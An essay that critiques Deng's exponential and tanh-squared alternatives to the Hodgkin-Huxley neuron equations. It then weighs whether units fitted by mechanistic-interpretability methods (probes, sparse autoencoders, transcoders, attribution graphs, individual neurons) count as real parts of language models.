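The letters n, m and h are a tribute to the 1952 model but have new meanings. They are not proportions and can be much larger than 1. Each τ is a rate per millisecond, not a duration.

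In this model, the outward gating current holds the membrane at rest. A stimulus has to overcome the largest gating current the membrane can produce, and this sets the threshold. Above the threshold, the gating conductance collapses, sodium flows in and V rises. The sodium current weakens as V nears sodium's equilibrium potential, while the potassium current keeps growing exponentially. Once the potassium current exceeds the sodium current, V falls and both conductances fall with it.

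The pump's constant λ does not appear in the four equations, and Deng took the two equilibrium potentials from the 1952 data, as Hodgkin and Huxley had. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the pump law.

### One voltage trace from axon 17

Deng fitted the equations to a recorded action potential from axon 17. He fixed the capacitance, the two equilibrium potentials and ḡ_K, which he worked out from the 1952 paper. A computer search then adjusted the other eight constants. He reports a relative error per data point of 0.0082 for his model, compared with 0.0595 for the original Hodgkin-Huxley model and 0.0395 for that model after refitting.

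The comparison with 0.0595 is unfair because Hodgkin and Huxley took their constants from voltage-clamp records and then predicted the impulse, whereas Deng adjusted his constants to match the impulse itself. The refitted figure is a better comparison, but the search was only for a local minimum near its starting values, so other constants might have done better. Deng also fitted only selected points of the trace: its ends, its highest and lowest points, and its inflection points, where the curve starts bending the other way. These are few points for eight adjustable constants.

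Deng also counts 13 fewer parameters in his model than in the 1952 one, and suggests that Hodgkin and Huxley overfitted their data. The difference is nearer 11, because he counts four constants each for α_n and α_m when only three are independent. In each formula, v₀ has to be the same in the numerator and the exponent, or it would become infinite at some voltage.

Eleven is still a lot, but overfitted models usually do badly on new kinds of data, and the 1952 equations predicted the conduction velocity to within about 11%. Deng shows that his model can produce a travelling pulse but does not compare its speed with a measured one.

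His model also needed more equations for some phenomena. To get the right time scale for the oscillations that follow a hyperpolarisation, he split the gating current into two parts that respond differently, which added a fifth equation and two constants. This split is an extra hypothesis about one current, the kind of addition he objected to in the 1952 model.

### Back to the voltage clamp

The clamp records are a harder test, because Deng did not fit his model to them. His constants determine the steady potassium conductance at any voltage, and Hodgkin and Huxley tabulated the measured values for the same axon, axon 17. Conductances are in millisiemens per square centimetre.

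| Depolarisation (mV) | Measured | Deng's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.09 |
| 26 | 6.84 | 0.23 |
| 51 | 13.27 | 1.02 |
| 88 | 18.60 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 20.00 | 19.5 |
| 109 | 20.70 | 33.5 |

The law and the measurements agree near 100 mV and almost nowhere else. At 26 mV the law gives a conductance that is too low by a factor of 30. Between 88 and 109 mV the measured conductance was levelling off and rose by only 11%, while under the law it would rise by a factor of about 3.5. An exponential never levels off, but a membrane has a limited number of channels, and its conductance can't rise further once they are all open.

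An exponential is a reasonable description when very few channels are open. Hodgkin and Huxley derived one for that case from *Boltzmann's principle*, which gives the proportion of particles in each of two positions from the energy difference between the positions. They found that well below its maximum, potassium conductance grows by a factor of e every 5 or 6 mV, and sodium conductance does so every 4 mV. Deng's fitted values of b are 16.6 and 18.4 mV, so his curves are about three or four times too shallow when few channels are open.

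Deng's equations describe sodium inactivation less well. If the clamp holds V constant, m and h both approach their final values as e^(−10t), with t in milliseconds. The sum of the sodium and gating currents therefore changes as a single exponential, which cannot rise and then fall, whereas the recorded sodium current does. In this respect the model is closer to an axon treated with pronase than to an ordinary one. The model can still produce an impulse because the falling voltage shuts off the sodium current, but an ordinary axon does not produce its impulse this way.

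### A gating current that never stops

Deng treats the gating current as another ohmic current, with its own conductance and reversal potential. This works fairly well for a sudden large depolarisation. The model produces a burst of outward current, rather like the recorded one, that mostly dies away within a few tenths of a millisecond.

The resemblance does not hold at rest. With the fitted constants, the membrane settles at about −53 mV, where a gating current of about 17 microamperes per square centimetre flows out continuously and cancels an almost equal inflow of sodium. Real gating charges are part of the channel protein and can move only a short way. With 330 sodium channels per square micrometre and 12 to 14 charges on each, the total gating charge is about 70 nanocoulombs per square centimetre. A current of that size would use it up in about 4 ms.

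The direction of the model's current is also wrong. In a squid axon, the gating charge moves back inwards when the clamp returns the membrane to rest. In the model, the current flows outwards whenever V is above −56 mV, so it still flows outwards at rest.

Below −56 mV the gating current becomes inward and extremely large. Holding the membrane at −77.5 mV, which is 30 mV below the resting potential Deng assumed for axon 17, would take a steady current of about 4,200 microamperes per square centimetre. Under the 1952 equations, the same displacement from rest would take about 12. The large currents result from an exponential with the sign reversed, and one trace of an impulse could hardly have revealed them, since V spends so little time that low.

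### Replacing the exponential with a symmetry

A version of the model appeared in *Alternative models to Hodgkin-Huxley equations* (*Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*, 2017). In *Neuron model with conductance-resistance symmetry*, Deng (2019) called the model "semi-mechanistic" and replaced the exponential.

The new argument starts from the fact that resistance is one divided by conductance. Suppose one person models a channel's conductance and another models its resistance. Deng requires both to arrive at equations of the same form. The simplest suitable law he found for how the steady conductance g changes with voltage is

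$$\frac{dg}{dV} = \eta\sqrt{\frac{g}{\bar g}}\,(\bar g - g) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \bar g\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{\eta\,(V-Q)}{2}\right)$$

for V above a cut-off voltage Q, and zero below it. Here η sets how steeply the conductance rises, and ḡ is now the maximum conductance. A law of the same form governs how the conductance changes over time.

This curve levels off. With Deng's potassium constants, the conductance rises by 12 to 15% between depolarisations of 88 and 109 mV, depending on the resting potential assumed. The measured rise was 11%. Deng fitted two of those constants to the 1952 data on steady potassium conductance, so the agreement is a successful fit rather than a prediction, but the exponential could not have been fitted well to those data.

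The symmetry itself is weaker support than it looks. Every law for conductance implies a law for resistance that describes the same currents, and nothing about a membrane requires the two laws to have the same mathematical form. Deng also acknowledges that infinitely many functions satisfy the requirement and that he used the simplest. Hodgkin and Huxley also chose α_n partly for its simplicity.

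When a computer solves the new equations, a calculated conductance that reaches zero stays there. Deng adds a small number, ε, to prevent this and interprets it as channels opening spontaneously. The addition also produces a leak current. With ε at 10⁻⁴, the leak conductance is 0.0074 millisiemens per square centimetre, about a fortieth of the 1952 value. The 2019 model still has no sodium inactivation.

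*The existence of solitary wave solutions for the neuron model* (Cheng, Li and Yu, 2022) studies these equations mathematically. A solitary wave represents an impulse that travels along the axon at constant speed and shape. Proving that one exists would be a useful check on the equations, but a real axon could still conduct at a speed quite different from the wave's.

Melendy and Blue (2026), in *The Lie Group Basis of Neuronal Membrane Architecture*, argue that three symmetries determine the 1952 equations, including the exponents in m³h and n⁴. But they describe these symmetries as "observed properties of the HH equations", which makes the argument nearly circular. They also argue that gating must follow a first-order equation because the laws are the same at all times, but the laws for a swinging pendulum are also the same at all times, and its equation is second-order. And since n⁶ fits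 the potassium current better than n⁴, a proof that the exponent has to be four would rule out an exponent that fits better.

### Unification or mechanism?

Deng's law could have failed these tests even if his criterion were a good one, but the criterion has a separate problem. Covering many cases with few assumptions is what philosophers call *unification*, and it is not obviously the same as finding a mechanism, as his own example of Newton shows.

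Newton's law helps to explain why planets orbit the sun, and in that explanation it also satisfies the parts criterion, since the sun and planets are real parts and the forces are causal relations between them. But it does not explain attraction itself, because it specifies nothing that produces gravity. Similarly, if Deng's law for channels were accurate, it could help to explain the impulse, but it would not explain why a channel's conductance depends on voltage, because that dependence is what it states. Craver's objection to the equations for n, m and h would apply unchanged to Deng's law.

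A model can pass either criterion and fail the other:

| | Holds for a whole type | Made for one case |
|---|---|---|
| **Describes the parts that produce the phenomenon** | Goldman's derivation of equilibrium potentials | A state model of one kind of sodium channel |
| **Does not describe them** | Newton's law, as an account of attraction | A lookup table of one axon's conductances |

Vaccaro (2017) is an example of the upper right. He assumes that a sodium channel has two independent activation sensors and that activation and inactivation affect each other. He reduces the resulting six-state model to four states, and the probability that the channel is open becomes m²h. The model describes identifiable parts of a channel, although real sodium channels have four sensors. Nothing in it is meant to apply to potassium channels.

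Goldman's derivation passes both tests, which may be why Deng didn't need to distinguish them. It applies to every ion, and it describes what produces the potential, namely ions diffusing one way while the field drives them the other.

*The Computational Lens* (2023) calls the Hodgkin-Huxley model a "seminal example" of the mechanistic approach and puts Newton's law in the same tradition. The word "mechanistic" there seems to refer to something like a precise mathematical account of how a system changes over time. That is a weaker requirement than Craver's or Deng's, so usage doesn't settle the question either.

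A hypothesis about all channels has more chances to be wrong than a hypothesis about one, so it is worth more if it survives testing. It can also save work. When Deng wanted his model to produce bursts of impulses, he added a chloride current with the same exponential law, so he did not have to invent a new function.

But Deng did have to choose new constants for chloride. His b is 16.6 mV for potassium, 18.4 for sodium and 50 for chloride, whereas Newton's gravitational constant is the same for every pair of bodies and D/μ is the same for every singly charged positive ion. Only the form of Deng's law is common to the three ions. The 1952 functions for n and m also share a form, so the two models differ less in generality than he suggests.

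The criterion also depends on what counts as a type. If the type is "gate", the equation dx/dt = α(1 − x) − βx covers every gate in the 1952 model. If the type is "ion conductance", the sodium conductance is an exception because it inactivates. Deng counts gating as a separate type from activation, so he can give it a separate law. He assigns a gating current to the sodium channel but not to the potassium channel, although experimenters have recorded gating currents from both.

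Looking at the parts is a good way to settle such questions. Sodium and potassium channels both have S4 segments that move when the voltage changes, so we should expect one account of activation to cover both. The linker that plugs the sodium channel is a separate structure, so a model can reasonably have a separate hypothesis for it. Deng's model lost inactivation because it had no such hypothesis.

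### Other laws for many channels

Physiologists have other ways of covering many channels at once, and some rest on better-established physics than Deng's. *Thermodynamic models* treat each movement of a gate as the crossing of an energy barrier. The voltage raises or lowers the barrier, and the rate depends exponentially on its height:

$$\alpha = A\,e^{\delta zV/V_T}, \qquad \beta = B\,e^{-(1-\delta)zV/V_T}$$

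Here z is the charge that moves, V_T is about 25 mV, and δ is how far along its path, in electrical terms, the charge meets the barrier. Dividing α by the sum of α and β gives the steady proportion in the open position, which is an S-shaped curve:

$$n_\infty = \frac{1}{1+(B/A)\,e^{-zV/V_T}}$$

It is exponential at low voltages, like Deng's law, and levels off at high ones. It also includes a charge that experimenters can measure by other means.

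Lecture slides from Texas A&M University report a close fit between such a derivation and the 1952 formulas for potassium, but the fit is unlikely to hold over the whole range of voltages. In axon 17, α_n rose from 0.085 per millisecond at a depolarisation of 6 mV to 0.192 at 26 mV. If it had kept rising exponentially at that pace, it would have reached about 5.7 at 109 mV, but Hodgkin and Huxley found only 0.915. The simple barrier model therefore needs a further assumption, such as several barriers in a row, to match the rates at large depolarisations.

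Hodgkin and Huxley had a similar difficulty with h. Its steady values agreed with Boltzmann's principle for a charged particle that blocks sodium when it reaches the inside of the membrane. They called this encouraging, but noted that such a theory did not give satisfactory functions for α_h and β_h without "further ad hoc assumptions". Thermodynamics fixes only the ratio of the two rates, because each rate also depends on the particle's path between the two positions.

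One can also use thermodynamics without assuming a particular path from closed to open. Sandipan Chowdhury and Baron Chanda worked out the free energy of channel opening in a "virtually model-free way" (Medical Xpress, 2011). The free-energy difference between a closed and an open channel is the same whatever intermediate steps the channel takes, so this kind of analysis can apply to channels that open in very different ways but cannot by itself reveal which steps a particular channel takes.

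*Poisson-Nernst-Planck* models extend Goldman's approach from equilibrium to flowing currents. For each kind of ion, the flux J combines diffusion with drift in the field, and the charges in turn determine the electric potential φ:

$$J = -D\left(\frac{dc}{dx} + \frac{z\,c}{V_T}\frac{d\phi}{dx}\right), \qquad \frac{d^2\phi}{dx^2} = -\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}$$

Here z is the ion's charge, ρ is the density of charge and ε is the permittivity, which measures how strongly the material weakens an electric field. Setting J to zero gives the equilibrium potential again. These equations hold for any ion in any pore wide enough for ions to behave roughly as a continuous fluid. They describe how ions move through a pore that is already open, so a model of the impulse also needs a description of how pores open and close, for which Hodgkin and Huxley used three gating variables.

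A less ambitious approach is to keep one set of equations and change the constants for each channel. *A single kinetic model for all human voltage-gated sodium channels* (Balbi, 2017) aims to do this for one family of channels. *From Squid to Mammals with the HH Model* (Krouchev, Rattay and colleagues, 2015) uses a family of Hodgkin-Huxley models to move between species by continuously varying the voltage at which half the sodium channels activate.

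*Neuronal excitability and parameter variability in the Hodgkin-Huxley model* describes simulations with many different sets of constants. The model neurons mostly responded to a sustained stimulus with a single impulse and then silence, as the squid axon does when the animal escapes. The study concludes that the 1952 constants occupy only one region of a wider range of workable values. The form of the equations is evidently more general than Hodgkin and Huxley's numbers, which they had expected to change for other nerves. Such results support the form as a useful template, but they are not much evidence that its terms correspond to real parts, since an inaccurate form with enough adjustable constants can also fit many cells.

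*Towards a unified gating scheme for the CNBD ion channel family* (Lin and Chanda, 2026) discusses channels that share an overall structure but respond to voltage in opposite ways. Ether-à-go-go channels open when the membrane depolarises, whereas hyperpolarisation-activated channels open when it hyperpolarises. Deng's 2015 law of activation, dg/dV = g/b with b positive, is false for hyperpolarisation-activated channels. His 2019 theory allows an ion channel to have either sign, but it does not explain why closely related channels differ. To explain that, a unified scheme has to include how the voltage sensor connects to the pore.

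## Fitted stand-ins and the search for a network's parts

Physiologists had to infer ion channels from currents before they could see them. Researchers who study a trained network already have all its weights, but there are too many for a list of them to explain much, so they fit simpler models to the network. Most of these models break the network's activity into units that people can label. Researchers disagree about whether these units are parts of the network or only a convenient description of it.

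### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field by four properties of the explanations it seeks. The explanations are *model-level*, meaning they concern the network itself and not the software around it, such as a program that lets it search the web. They are *ontic*, meaning they refer to things that exist in the network. They are also *causal-mechanistic*, meaning they describe how the input leads to the output step by step, without gaps, and they are *falsifiable*.

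The ontic and causal-mechanistic requirements together come close to the parts criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with those that appeal to general laws. Under their definition, a law that met Deng's generality criterion would be mechanistic only if it also described the causal steps.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer, over some set of inputs. A table of sums and a procedure for adding column by column both give 95 for 36 + 59, but at most one can match how a particular network computes the answer.

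In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook think researchers should study a complex network as biologists study an organism. Researchers would look for the network's *functional organisation*, meaning the organised activities of the components that matter to its behaviour. To find it, they break a behaviour into sub-functions (decomposition), assign each one to a part (localisation), and test the assignment by manipulating the part.

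One of their examples is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the important region of an image would mark the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict.

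### More features than neurons

Single neurons were useful parts to look for in CLIP, but they seemed much less promising elsewhere. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an image network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two activations and needs to represent three features. It can place them 120° apart:

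$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). A later neuron that detects the second feature takes the dot product of these with d₂ and gets −½, which its function f turns into zero, so the overlap causes no error. If the first two features are present together, the result for each is ½ instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. The first activation changes for all three features, so anyone who looked at it alone would call it polysemantic.

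If networks work like this, the features are real but do not line up with individual neurons, and researchers need a way to find their directions.

### Probes

A *linear probe* looks for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects the activations x for many inputs with and without the property, and fits a direction w and a constant b so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

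is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. The probe does not reproduce any of the network's behaviour. If it is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use that information.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose a probe can tell whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the network uses this information, removing it should make the network worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Testing for misrepresentation requires another experiment, such as copying the relevant activations from "The parents" into a run on "The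 parent" and checking whether the network now tends to continue with "are". Fitting the probe tests only the first condition, and testing the other two requires interventions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a list of properties in advance. It is a small second network that converts the activations x into a longer list of units f, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

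$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the original activations, which I will take to have length one, and researchers treat these directions as candidate features. In the basic version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the units:

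$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Suppose x = (4, 3) and λ = 0.1, ignoring the constants. An autoencoder with one unit for each axis can rebuild x perfectly with activations of 4 and 3. The loss is then just the penalty, 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7. A single unit with direction (0.8, 0.6) can also rebuild x perfectly, with an activation of 5 and a loss of 0.5. Lowering that activation to 4.95 reduces the loss slightly further, to 0.4975, because the penalty falls by 0.005 while the squared error rises by only 0.0025.

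If activations like (4, 3) are common, training therefore favours the single diagonal unit. This is the right result if the network has one feature in that direction, but the network might instead have two features, one along each axis, that often occur together. The loss would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on x and not on what the later layers do with x. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and correspond to directions.

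Researchers can test an autoencoder by putting $\hat x$ into the network in place of x. When OpenAI did this in 2024 with a 16-million-unit autoencoder for GPT-4, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Researchers can also change one unit to test whether its direction affects the output. An effect doesn't show that the network uses that direction as a separate variable, since moving x along the diagonal in the example would also affect a network that uses only the two axes.

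### Transcoders and replacement models

A language model alternates layers of attention heads with layers of neurons called *MLPs*. Each layer reads from a running total, called the *residual stream*, and adds its output to that total. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in the model, using only a few active units. A *transcoder* also uses only a few active units, but it approximates an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation.

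In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained *cross-layer transcoders* for two of Anthropic's models. Each unit in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for an experimental 18-layer model had 10 million units, with about 88 active for each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units, with about 235 active for each token, and an error of 21.7%.

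Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original this often is a poor guide to it.

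They therefore corrected the replacement separately for each prompt. At each layer and token, they added a fixed error term equal to whatever the transcoder had missed, and they froze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the units are real, because the error terms guarantee it. Hodgkin and Huxley could have matched any recorded impulse in the same way, by adding the difference between the recording and their calculation at every instant.

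An *attribution graph* shows how the units in this corrected replacement affect one another and the output. The contribution of unit s to unit t is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effective weight between them on that prompt. The contributions to a unit add up to its total input, apart from constants. Graphs can have millions of connections even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar units by hand.

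Their graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has parallel paths. Some units estimate the sum, while others handle the final digits. One group of the latter responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Together the paths give 95.

### Testing the graphs

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it on that model. They reversed the sign of a group of units' activations, injected the result into the model, and recorded the effect on later units and the output. When they suppressed the units for a number ending in 6, the model gave 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was unchanged, and the final digit was the one obtained by adding 9 to itself. When they suppressed the units for a number ending in 9, the same reasoning predicted 92, but the model gave 91.

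Such case studies are fairly lenient tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several units at once and mainly checked the direction of the effects. They tried the intervention at different layers and used whichever gave the largest effect. They also kept attention patterns frozen, so the experiments left out any effect the changes would normally have had on attention.

Their broader measurements are more informative. For pairs of units, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier unit. They also made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the normalised error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

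Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better, but they predicted the direction of these responses slightly worse and their size considerably worse. Improving the fit therefore did not improve the account of the mechanism. This is also a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness, which requires activations to match over a chosen set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues note that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the original and could fail on unfamiliar inputs.

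The method also fails to give a useful graph for many prompts. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Attention is a common reason for failure. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a unit for the correct option but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Error terms are another common reason. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

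Other laboratories have taken up the method despite these problems. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend it.

### Are the fitted units parts?

The units partly meet Craver's tests for real parts. Experimenters can use the units to change a network's answers in fairly predictable ways, whereas no one had comparable control over the gating particles in 1952. But a real part should also have stable properties, and the units change with the size of the dictionary, the set of units a researcher decides to fit.

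Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a unit that was active on all of them, but each unit they found was active on only some. The units also became more specific as the transcoder became larger, which researchers call *feature splitting*. A unit for one concept in a small dictionary may correspond to several narrower units in a larger one, and the fit doesn't show which version the network uses.

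In the related problem of *feature absorption*, a general unit fails to activate in cases that a more specific unit covers. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty encourages such gaps. If a New York unit already includes the direction for U.S. cities, activating the general unit as well adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

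Cross-layer units can also merge steps that are separate in the network. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders fitted to each layer separately showed a chain of seven Copenhagen units, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to units in the first layer. Its graph was easier to read but left out a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark units reinforced each other. If the original model has that process too, the simpler graph has the wrong causal structure.

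One reply is that concepts exist at several levels of generality, so a small dictionary and a large one can both be right, just as "dog" and "spaniel" can both describe the same animal. Some researchers now train nested dictionaries, called Matryoshka autoencoders, in which a small set of general units has to work without the more specific ones. The reply is a reasonable answer to splitting, though researchers still have to find out which level matters to a given computation. It is less convincing for absorption, because "U.S. cities except two" is not a more general or more specific version of any useful concept.

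Another objection comes from autoencoders trained on networks with random weights. These networks have no learned mechanism to find, yet their autoencoders often score about as well on common overall measures as those trained on learned networks. One possible reason is that the text itself contains sparse, recognisable features, which random layers largely preserve. A unit that responds to legal language may then reflect a real property of the text without being part of anything the network learned to do.

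This result is a reason to doubt the scores more than to doubt every unit. Some units in trained networks clearly do arise from learned computation, and a random network can't add or recall capitals, so an intervention would have no such ability to disrupt. But if a unit is easy to label, that is weak evidence that it is one of the network's parts, and researchers should run the same analysis on a random network as a control.

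Physiologists could at least check the states of a fitted Markov model against the structure of a protein. Interpretability researchers have a network's weights, but the weights do not identify which combinations to count as parts.

### Decomposing weights and training sparser networks

Researchers including Lee Sharkey have proposed decomposing the weights instead of the activations. They write a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices,

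$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_k$$

and look for a sum in which each input needs only a few of the terms. Suppose W doubles the first of two numbers and triples the second. One can split it into a matrix that does the doubling and another that does the tripling. For the input (1, 0), removing the second matrix changes nothing, while the input (1, 1) needs both.

The terms must add up to the original weights, so a successful decomposition accounts for the whole computation, whereas a transcoder leaves some error. But a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so researchers fit the boundaries between terms using an optimisation that favours few and simple terms. The method was first demonstrated on toy networks, where researchers already knew which terms to expect.

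A different approach is to train a network so that it is easier to decompose. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, and found small circuits for simple tasks. If a neuron has only five connections, a researcher can check all of them, which is hardly possible with thousands. Researchers can then study the network's own parts instead of a fitted stand-in. But this is a new network, so finding a mechanism in it does not show that an ordinary network trained on the same text uses the same one.

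### The return to neurons

Both approaches accept that the neurons of an ordinary network are poor units. Several groups have recently challenged that assumption.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. Many of those comparisons used MLP outputs, each of which mixes contributions from many neurons. When they used the neurons' activations instead, they needed circuits only about a hundredth of the size.

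They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, with sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject. They ranked the neurons by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activations. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb form, m, and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{circuit} - m_{none}}{m_{full} - m_{none}}$$

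where $m_{none}$ is the value with every neuron set to its average. If the full model scored 4, the circuit 3.6 and the model without any neurons 0, the faithfulness would be 0.9. With a better method of ranking, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them almost completely removed the preference. This was about as good as circuits made from autoencoder units. The ranking relied on a simplified version of the model, but the final test was an intervention on the original.

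Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's best-known case studies, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups Anthropic had found in a different model using transcoders. Changing any group except the one for "state" altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

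Craver asks for this kind of agreement between techniques. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the researchers knew which groups to expect and hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the neurons. In a second result, which involved less selection, adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions about capitals.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), goes further and argues that the field misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped publish the best-known example, in which a car feature in Inception v1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. According to the superposition account, later neurons should recover the car from that combination, but Cammarata now says none of them do.

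Cammarata also retrained the image network with an improved architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of those in the new version were. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *neuron poles*, and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

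Many of the apparently unrelated jobs have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such examples are persuasive, but they also show how much the 90% figure depends on what someone is willing to call one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and describes the figure as a rough indication from preliminary audits.

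*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer measurements on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, an AI judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues then removed neurons and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This is a stronger test than labelling because it checks whether a description can predict activations well enough to partly replace the neuron. However, the test covered only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really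 are polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the measurement to 23 open models. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons a model had to keep for each token. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Qwen figure was also less striking once the test included an expert that is always active and that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that expert counted, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%.

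These results are compatible with the small circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because a few hundred neurons may be enough to choose between "is" and "are", while predicting ordinary text draws on many abilities at once. An explanation with 286,000 terms for each token would be too long for anyone to follow, even if every term had a clear label. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

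In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a research programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged only by the inputs that activate it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

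The two studies counted different things, so that figure does not confirm Cammarata's 90%. Cammarata would count a neuron that promoted "John" in one context and something unrelated in another as having two functions, but the same neuron would pass Shone and Dunlap's test as long as it never did both at once. Their result is still encouraging for anyone tracing a single prompt, where only the neuron's contribution in that context matters.

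Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread across neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So single neurons may be interpretable without being the units in which a network stores facts.

Returning to neurons removes the stand-in but not all of the fitting. To read what a neuron contributes, Shone and Dunlap used the *J-lens*, which translates activations inside a model into the concepts they represent. The translation is an average over many positions in text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of those positions are noisy enough to corrupt it. Arora and colleagues also used fitted descriptions of neurons. Each was the best of 20 candidates at predicting when the neuron would be active, though the automatic description of the "John"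 neuron did not mention John.

A neuron is therefore a real part of a network in a way that an autoencoder unit may not be, but claims about it can still be wrong. Similarly, physiologists still disagreed about how far the ion channel's S4 segment moves after they had isolated the protein.

Neurons compare fairly well with fitted tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen without additional training could steer a model about as well as trained methods. Such neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

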